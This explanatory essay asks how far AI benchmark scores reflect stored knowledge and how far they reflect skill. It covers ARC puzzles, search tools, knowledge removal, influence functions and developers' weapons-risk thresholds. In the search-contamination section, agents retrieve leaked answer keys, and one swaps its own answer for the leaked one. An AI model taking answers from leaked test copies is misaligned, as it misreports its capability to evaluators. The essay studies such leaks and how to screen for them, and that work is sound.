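Models that have never read ordinary text show how much practice alone can achieve. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small model, trained only on ARC puzzles, that scored 44% and 7%. CompressARC, an even smaller program, starts afresh each time and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, so at least a fifth of them require neither world knowledge nor practice on other puzzles, although CompressARC's designer built some useful assumptions into it.

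Chollet and colleagues argue that large models' scores on both puzzle versions have become less trustworthy. The private puzzles are new, but they are so similar to the public ones that a model can "overfit" to the whole family of puzzles without having seen any of the answers. Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working. These are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. ARC puzzles must have been well represented in the model's training data. The researchers say they can't tell how much this helped, or whether the developer intended it.

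The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) has a similarly sceptical title. But the improvement is still a capability gain, because a model that solves private puzzles has inferred rules it hadn't met, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal any of them. How far the gain extends beyond puzzles of this kind remains in dispute, as with the model that learned to solve one set of murder mysteries and got no better at another.

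GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so its skill transferred poorly, even allowing for the different harness with which OpenAI tripled that score. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game's parts and rules, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With the Provider Adapter, it also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Because the games are unpublished, recalled answers can't easily explain this behaviour. ARC Prize also attributed Claude Opus 5's earlier lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

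Even so, counting actions measures only what a player learns during the game, not any practice beforehand. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games after seeing the public ones in March. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Scores from models released before then will be the most informative, because their developers can't have trained them on its format.

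### Comparing models that have read the same text

Giving two models the same unfamiliar document holds some knowledge equal, since neither can score higher just because it had stored more of the document's contents. The models may still differ in background knowledge. A model trained on more linguistics will probably get more out of a Kalamang grammar, and running both models without the book won't reveal that advantage. The document also has to stay unfamiliar. Newly generated fictitious texts, like those in *MemoReason*, meet this requirement.

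In the KRUX results on MMLU-Pro, the maths-trained Qwen model led the original by 7.9 points when each had only its own facts, and by 5.1 points when both had R1's facts in the prompt. The equivalent lead for Llama shrank from 11.9 points to 8.5. On GPQA, neither lead shrank. Better recall may account for the part of the MMLU-Pro lead that disappeared. The remaining two thirds or so can't be due to a lack of R1's facts, because both models were given them, so the trained models are probably better at using facts to reach an answer.

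## Search engines and other tools during a test

Li and colleagues gave each model the facts it might need. A model with a search engine has to find them itself, so its score also depends on the search engine, on what is online that day and on the program that passes web pages to the model. An evaluator can measure either the model alone or the model together with its tools.

A model can score very differently with and without search. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and reads pages by itself, with search on and off. Search roughly tripled its score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from over a hundred fields. It more than doubled the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but made little difference on GPQA.

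### Two models, with and without tools

Testing two models with and without search can help explain why one leads. Suppose each question requires certain facts and the ability to use them. Model A has stored the facts for 60% of the questions and model B for 45%, and each solves 80% of the questions it has the facts for. Without search, A scores 48% and B scores 36%. If search gives both models the facts for 90% of the questions, they both score 72%, and A's lead disappears.

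Model C has stored as many facts as A but solves only 60% of the questions for which it has the facts. Its closed-book score is 36%, the same as B's, but search raises it only to 54% because search doesn't fix C's lack of skill.

Real scores on HLE show both patterns. Moonshot AI's model announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and a table by R&D World (2026) gives those for Claude Mythos Preview.

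| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |

Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.3 points without tools but has no lead with them, the same pattern as with A and B. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 falls only from 7.0 points to 6.8 with tools, which suggests that this lead comes mostly from skill.

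Other explanations are possible. GPT-5.6 Sol may reason less well than Opus 4.8 but make up for it by searching better. The two may also have had different tools, since Moonshot AI's figures for Opus 4.8 match Anthropic's published figures. Part of Mythos Preview's lead could still come from knowledge. HLE's developers chose questions that a quick internet search can't answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, so a model that has stored an obscure fact keeps its advantage if the others can't find it.

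### When the search finds the test

An agent may also find the test's answers online, which Han and colleagues call search-time contamination. They ran three Perplexity agents and found that the agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions in HLE, 1% in SimpleQA and 2–4% in GPQA. On one HLE question, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, found the official one and gave that instead.

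The affected questions might just have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, but there were so few of them that the overall HLE score changes by only about half a point. The true effect is probably larger, since the check covered a single website. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell further. Some of the newer pages may have contained leaked answers, but others may simply have been useful.

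Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at every page that Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent visited during six medical tests. A language model judged whether each page revealed the answer. The last column gives the share of questions for which at least one page did:

| Test | Search off | Search on | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
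| MMLU (medical part) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA (longer questions) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE (149 medical questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from legitimate sources, unless the judge missed many leaks. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, the leaks account for about 2.5 of the 15 points search added.

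Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. They seem to have compared the overall score of 24.8% with the 20.8% on questions for which no suspicious web address appeared in the search results. But a suspicious address doesn't mean the agent saw an answer. The agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, and marking all three wrong would lower the score by 2 points.

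An agent can find most of a test's answers online and gain very little if it could already answer nearly all the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Screening for leaked answers

Some test developers put a marker string in their files, a distinctive piece of text that lets others recognise the test and filter it out. This works only if everyone who copies the files keeps the marker. In 2025, Han and colleagues found that users had removed it from copies of HLE and GPQA. Both tests also required permission to download, but people with access had uploaded copies that anyone could download.

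Evaluators can also block websites or exclude pages published after a certain date, but date filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested them with questions that ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened. For 41% of the questions, Google's filter let through a page that directly revealed the answer, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. One cause was that publishers had later updated old articles.

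The leaked pages made a poor forecaster look good. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The model scored 0.10 with the leaked pages and 0.24 without them. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

Reviewing the logs afterwards can catch leaks that the filters miss. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the company blocks sites known to discuss the test when it runs HLE with tools. It also has a Claude model read the record of every run, and marks an answer wrong if it confirms that the tested model took the answer from such a site.

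This kind of review can also miss cases. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research with 1,266 questions, after an improved check found three more "unintended solutions" in the model's best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found nine more, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

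Marking every such answer wrong probably overcorrects. In runs that used several agents at once, the new check flagged 11 problems for each model. When Anthropic reran these problems with the leaks blocked, Opus 4.6 still solved eight and Sonnet 4.6 five, so together the models could find more than half of the answers without the leaked material.

Another solution is to replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers are spreading through papers, leaderboards and published logs, and introduces a version of the benchmark in which the agent searches only Wikipedia. This keeps out most leaks and gives every agent the same sources, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how an agent would do on the open web.

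### Is searching a capability?

Like Ryle's cook, a web researcher needs skill to use written information. They have to choose what to search for, judge which pages to trust and combine the information they find. A model with this skill can apply it to new questions, so the skill is a capability, even though its purpose is to acquire knowledge.

BrowseComp is meant to measure how well models can find information on the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes how people wrote questions that were hard to solve but had short, easily checked answers, then confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent couldn't solve them. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% and Kimi K3 scored 91.2%, according to Moonshot AI.

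A model may already know the answer to a BrowseComp question, or know enough to guess it. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) gave models four attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools and 73.0% with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them. Both models used the same tools and settings, and search reduced the gap between them from 24 points to 3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found far more of its answers by searching, although the scores with tools alone make the two models look about equally good at it.

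The researchers then let six models search a fixed collection from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. The models solved an average of 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% without search. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm guesses, and that they should have kept a plausible answer when the search found nothing. That seems a little harsh, because a careful researcher might also drop a guess after finding no support for it, and some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were wrong.

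The logs are better evidence. More than half of the models' search queries were based on ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved. Even when a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the four models analysed used it less than a third of the time.

To keep answers out of the models' memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, the 11 models tested scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. The new questions don't seem harder to research than BrowseComp's, because people who had agreed to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.

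Some rankings changed as well. DeepSeek v3.2 was last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new test, and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The correlation between the two rankings was still 0.74, and with only 11 models it is hard to say how much of the change is due to chance.

Stored knowledge still helps with the older clues, so Fan and colleagues go too far when they argue that the remaining differences between models reflect "search strategy alone". The answer to one question is the name of a software product with a newly disclosed flaw, and the clues include a World Health Organization report published about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America. A model with stored knowledge of the eclipse and the report has less to look up. People also search better when they know the subject, so an evaluator probably can't remove this advantage completely, and may not want to.

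### Tools that supply facts and tools that do work

A search engine supplies facts, such as the name of a software product, while a tool that runs code mostly performs computations. On ZeroBench, a test of questions about images, being able to write and run Python programs raised Kimi K3's score from 23% to 41% and Claude Fable 5's from 23% to 46%. A program can enlarge part of an image or measure distances in it, but it can't look up the answer. The improvement is therefore a capability gain for the system, to which the model contributes by deciding what to compute and writing the program.

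The "with tools" scores on HLE combine both kinds of help. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search and code execution, and also periodically condensed its working so it could continue for up to 3 million tokens. We can't tell how much each contributed to its 7.9-point gain. Changing one tool at a time would show this. *TheoPhysEval* did so by turning off web search but still letting the agents run programs.

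### Testing the system that people will use

A safety threshold should apply to the system people will actually have. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any system that scored above 35% on MedXpertQA. Tongyi DeepResearch scores 28.5% with search off and 40.6% with search on, so only the result with search on would trigger the safeguards. Han and colleagues likewise caution against using offline tests to judge what a model can do online.

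A model's lack of hazardous knowledge in a closed-book test is little reassurance if users can connect it to a search engine. Even if the developer kept hazardous texts out of the training data, the model may be able to find and read them online. But whether the model adds to the danger depends on how much more people can do with it than with a search engine alone.

Evaluators should block copies of the test, because a real task doesn't come with an answer key. But if they also block legitimate sources that users could reach, the test will understate what the deployed system can do. If the developer later adds a tool or a larger working budget, the old result no longer describes the current system, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

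## Removing knowledge from a model and tracing where its skill comes from

Search engines and documents in the prompt give a model extra information. Researchers have also removed knowledge from models to see which skills remain. If a model loses the facts of a subject but reasons as well as before, its reasoning can't have depended much on those facts.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

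The most thorough way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they filtered out documents about areas of biology that people could misuse, as a possible safeguard for openly released models. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or about 8% of the pretraining documents.

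They measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

| Test | All data | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
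| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered model did no better than guessing, while its scores on the general tests hardly changed.

The researchers then tested whether the filtered models could use facts about the missing subject when given them in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on that subject, aiming for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so the filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. This is a basic ability, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could solve a hard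 problem in the subject after reading a textbook on it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text in the same way, but token by token instead of by whole document. Their largest filtered models would need about 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model in medicine. They describe their target as "medical capabilities", which is accurate because medical writing contains diagnoses and arguments as well as facts, and a filter that works by subject removes all of these. Such experiments can show that general skills don't need a subject's facts, but not that a model would remain skilled in the subject without them.

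### Erased or only hidden

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of text on the unwanted subject. When the model was shown the answer options, circuit breaking lowered its WMDP-Bio score more than filtering did.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The circuit-broken model soon answered the questions again, while the filtered models didn't improve. Since the articles couldn't have taught the missing facts, the circuit-broken model must have retained them. The filtered models were also slower to learn the subject when the researchers deliberately trained them on 305 million tokens about it.

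A low score after this kind of removal therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, and a skill that seems to survive without certain facts may still rely on them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that may avoid this problem by confining a subject's knowledge to chosen parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them later. In tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia, the deletion withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

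### Removing the weights used for recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, targeted memorised text in general rather than a single subject. They took an already trained model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, and split the weights of certain layers into simpler components that add up to the originals. For each component they estimated the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when that component changes, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text.

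Components that many texts use have a high average curvature. A component that helps to recite a few passages matters a lot for those passages and very little for anything else, so its average is low. Merullo and colleagues deleted the low-curvature components from three layers. Given the start of a memorised passage, the original model completed it word for word 99.9% of the time and the edited model 3.4%. Other skills suffered to very different degrees:

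| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions, open-book | 93–99% |
| Factual questions, closed-book | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Most of these results are what we would expect if knowledge and capability were separable, but performance on mathematics fell more than factual recall did. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's working was identical to the original's up to "20 + 80 + 160", but it then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

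Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised sums, like the imagined model that stored all 8,100 two-digit additions. Or it may calculate with specialised weights that do little else, and so look like weights that store memorised text when averaged over all kinds of writing. In the second case, arithmetic would still be a capability, just as a pocket calculator's adding circuit works for any numbers even though it can only add. Comparing the damage to common sums with the damage to sums of long random numbers, which are too numerous to store, might show which explanation is right.

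The edit also reduced accuracy on rare types of fact, such as a company's chief executive, by 78%, but changed accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, by only a few points. So the edit seems to remove whatever the model uses for only a few texts, whether or not that is knowledge. This fits Feldman's 2019 argument that a model has to memorise rare cases individually.

The percentages in the table may understate the damage on multiple-choice tests. A model that falls from 50% to 40% on a test with four options keeps 80% of its score but only 60% of its lead over random guessing. The edited model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) rising from 19.0 to 22.8. Circuit breaking only hid knowledge, so a weight edit needs the same fine-tuning test before anyone can say it has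 erased the memorised passages.

### Keeping facts in a separate store

A developer can also build a model so that its facts are outside the main network from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced a design in which the model looks facts up in a database while it writes. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, extended it to general web text. (This is a different Feldman from the one with the nightjar argument.)

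Other models first mark the facts in the training text, such as names and dates. During training, the main model gets no penalty for failing to predict a marked fact, so nothing directly rewards memorising it. The model learns instead to output a signal where a fact belongs. Its internal state at that point serves as a search query, and the store returns a short piece of text, which the model continues from. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries.

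Switching off the lookups shows what the model knows without the store. These are the results for a model with 360 million parameters, next to a standard model trained on the same text:

| Test of facts | Standard model | With store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
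| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude from the drop between the last two columns that the facts have moved out of the weights. But a good deal of knowledge evidently got into the weights anyway. Without its store, the new model scored about half as high as the standard one on TriviaQA, two thirds as high on T-REx, and nearly as high on PopQA. It scored higher than the standard model on FactScore, which checks the facts in short biographies.

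On tests of language understanding, the model with a store did about as well as the standard one. This is evidence that knowledge and skill can be separated, although models this small can't do much difficult reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the tiny model scored 21.7, about level with GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model. The test measures little besides access to facts, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

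Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University tried a larger design called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). The model has 27 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in a lookup table. At two points in the network, it uses the last two or three tokens to find an entry in the table and adds the stored numbers to its internal state. With the table switched off, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the facts.

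This shows little about reasoning. The model never ran without its table during training, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this mismatch makes results noisy on tasks that mix several abilities, so they focus on the two extremes.

Adding the table improved scores more on reasoning tests than on tests of factual recall. Compared with a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation, Engram gained 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, but 5.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 2.4 on the MATH competition problems. Cheng and colleagues think the table frees layers for other work. An ordinary model may need about six layers to recognize that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person, and a lookup can do much of that at once. In support of this, Engram's fifth layer most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the comparison model.

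If this explanation is right, better storage led to better reasoning on unseen questions. The table and the rest of the network are physically separate, but their contributions to a score don't simply add up. The table stores stock phrases such as "by the way" as well as facts.

Two other experiments changed or damaged a similar kind of memory. *EngramEdit* (2026) revised 2,000 facts by updating 9,253 entries. The model's recall of a revised fact depended mainly on the few updates linked to it, so single facts can be quite localised. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports that combining facts is more fragile than recalling them. With 75% of the memory disabled, the model still recalled 11.6% of single facts but answered only 0.1% of new questions that required two facts in sequence. If each fact had an independent 11.6% chance of being available, we would expect about 1.3%.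 Removing knowledge can therefore make scores on a reasoning test collapse even if the reasoning machinery is untouched, though the loss here was greater than missing facts alone would predict.

### Which training documents influence an answer

Instead of removing anything, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which training documents a model's answers depend on. Nobody can retrain a model without each of millions of documents in turn, as Feldman's definition of memorisation would require, so they estimated the result with influence functions:

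1. Calculate the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the model's answer more probable. Call it *a*.
2. Calculate the direction in which training on a document pushes the weights. Call it *d*.
3. Adjust *d* for the curvature *H*, because the same push moves the weights further where the loss is flat.
4. Multiply the two directions together, a · H⁻¹d. A large positive number means that the document made the answer more likely.

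Suppose a model has only two weights and we ignore the curvature. If *a* is (2, 1), a document with *d* = (3, 0) has an influence of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. A document with *d* = (−1, 2) has an influence of 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, because its two effects cancel.

Ruis and colleagues did this for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model and a sample of 5 million documents from the pretraining data. A typical reasoning question was (7 − 4) × 7, and others asked for the slope of a line between two points. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for its answer:

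| Model | Factual questions with answer found | Reasoning questions with answer found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

The documents that influenced answers to the slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. A formula or code for doing so appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one of these answers tended to influence the others too, whereas the answer to each factual question mostly depended on its own documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers. Such a procedure, like the school rule for addition,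 is both knowledge and part of a capability.

The main objection is that the sample contains only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the models may have retrieved their reasoning answers from rare documents that it missed. It clearly missed a lot, since it yielded the answers to only 30% of the larger model's factual questions. The best reply is that the sample did contain answers to reasoning steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents with those answers didn't rank among the influential ones. The study also left out fine-tuning data, and its influence scores measure how probable a piece of text is, which isn't quite the same as whether the answer is right.

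A model may learn from many documents which steps to take, but carry out each calculation with a narrow set of weights. That would explain the apparent conflict between these results and the weight-editing experiment, in which arithmetic behaved like recall. The sheep problem fits this explanation, because the edited model chose every step correctly and got only the final sum wrong.

### Patterns inside unmodified models

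Researchers have also looked for signs of recall and reasoning in models as they normally run. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal state of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after each had read a multiple-choice question but before it answered. They then trained a simple classifier to pick out the correct option from that state.

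On two knowledge tests, the classifier became increasingly accurate in the middle and later layers, so the answer was already present there in a readable form. For two of the three models, it did little better on a logic test and a mathematics test than a baseline of always naming the most common option. We would expect this if a model can recall a fact at once but has to write out its working to solve a problem. However, the classifier would also fail if the model couldn't answer the question. The contrast was also weaker in the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the classifier beat that baseline by 69 points on one knowledge test but only 22 on the other, not far above the 18 points on the logic test.

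Another apparent sign, the share of near-zero values in the early layers, depended on the format of the questions. It differed between benchmarks, but most of the original ordering disappeared when the researchers ended every prompt with the same word. Knowledge and reasoning tests didn't differ significantly on this measure before or after the change. Wang and colleagues make no causal claims, and they stress that evidence of specialised layers does "not imply a strict separation" between knowledge and reasoning.

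Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, split each answer into two phases. They prompted 15 models to answer quickly, which they treat as knowledge retrieval, and then slowly, and they attributed the change in score to reasoning. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right when answering quickly. If slow thinking corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones, the score rises to 65, and they would attribute the 15-point gain to reasoning. Slow thinking helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry but could hurt performance in subjects that depend mostly on facts. Larger models were better at both phases, but their knowledge improved more than their reasoning.

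The method takes little compute and needs no access to the weights, but quick and slow answers don't correspond neatly to recall and reasoning. A model can do some calculation inside its layers before a quick answer, and slow thinking can help it remember. For example, Li and colleagues' maths-trained models recalled more useful facts while working through a problem, and that recall would be counted as reasoning under this method.

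Yang and colleagues also report that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. Merullo and colleagues damaged factual recall by editing layers 23 to 25 of a 32-layer model, so the higher layers must at least help to retrieve facts, even if the facts are stored lower down.

Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than today's best. The separation may become clearer in larger models, since Rathi and Radford's filter worked better on them, and Ruis and colleagues found a stronger contrast between factual and reasoning questions in the larger of their two models. But small models can only show what happens to simple skills. Ruis and colleagues could study the smaller Command R model on just two of the mathematical tasks, two-step arithmetic and slopes, because it wasn't reliable enough at the others. None of the experiments removed number theory from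 a model that could disprove the unit distance conjecture. That skill combines many specialised results, so it may not survive such a loss as well as reading comprehension does.

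## Scaling-policy thresholds and the tests for weapons knowledge

Safety policies, often called scaling policies, give developers a practical reason to find out which of a model's skills depend on which facts. Many of the tests developers use to apply these policies are quizzes about biology and chemistry, so a model may score higher only because it has stored more facts.

### If-then commitments and limit evaluations

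Scaling policies grew out of the idea of an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay training or release until they are. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls capability X a tripwire. He looked for capabilities that might appear fairly soon, would be hard to guard against, and could plausibly create a substantial chance of enormous damage, such as a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. These criteria exclude many real harms. A model good at fraud could do damage, for example, but banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

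Two of Karnofsky's six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons. The basic one concerns people with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches it if it can advise such a person as well as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon. A model reaches the advanced tripwire if it can raise the weapons programmes of several moderately resourced states to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023.

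An earlier primer from the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published Karnofsky's paper, describes the safeguards the basic tripwire might trigger. The developer would release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and would store the model's weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree to these safeguards, because a developer whose models never reach the tripwire has to do little more than run the tests.

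Karnofsky paired each tripwire with a limit evaluation, the hardest test evaluators could in principle run for that capability. For the basic weapons tripwire, the model might guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. The tests that companies described in 2024 were much easier. Karnofsky writes that a model could answer questions about these weapons but still be "far short" of guiding an amateur reliably through making one. An adviser also has to work out what the amateur has done wrong, often from a poor description, and keep the project going over many steps.

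Limit evaluations are slow and expensive, so developers also need cheaper tests. Karnofsky suggests using any test that a model would have to pass to do well on the limit evaluation. If the model fails the cheaper test, the developer doesn't need to run the limit evaluation. A model that passes the limit evaluation may still lack the tripwire capability, because success under controlled conditions doesn't guarantee success outside them. But no harder practical test would remain, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume that the model may well have the capability.

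### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, does not.

| | Known weapons | New weapons | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could be catastrophic | The model can replace scarce experts, so a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists | For new weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
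| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention | For "High", unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | A world without generative AI |

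These definitions have changed several times. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that in March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes, much like Karnofsky's advanced tripwire. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new weapons to match the threat more closely. In 2024 Google had a level for helping a "non-expert" to develop known biological threats, which specified who would get the help more clearly than the present wording does. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

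OpenAI's wording may soon change too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite three months later.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic has moved away from strict if-then commitments. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it believes that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. For known weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3)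 protections, which include measures against theft of the model's weights and programs that block dangerous exchanges.

None of the companies says how much help a model must give to reach a threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's High threshold for biology as unclear. The threshold could mean that the model must enable most novices to succeed, or that enabling one in a hundred is enough. The difference matters because, even at one in a hundred, ten people would succeed if a thousand tried.

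### When it matters whether the advice was memorised

Dangerous advice does the same harm whether the model reasoned it out or recalled it, so the companies' thresholds don't require the advice to come from reasoning. OpenAI counts "access to expert knowledge" as part of the biological capability it tracks.

The thresholds depend on how much more people can achieve with the model than without it. Suppose a novice asks a model why an experiment failed, and the answer repeats an old forum post. If the novice could have found the post in a minute with a search engine, the model has added little. But if the post was one of thousands and the novice wouldn't have known what to search for, the model may have saved weeks of work.

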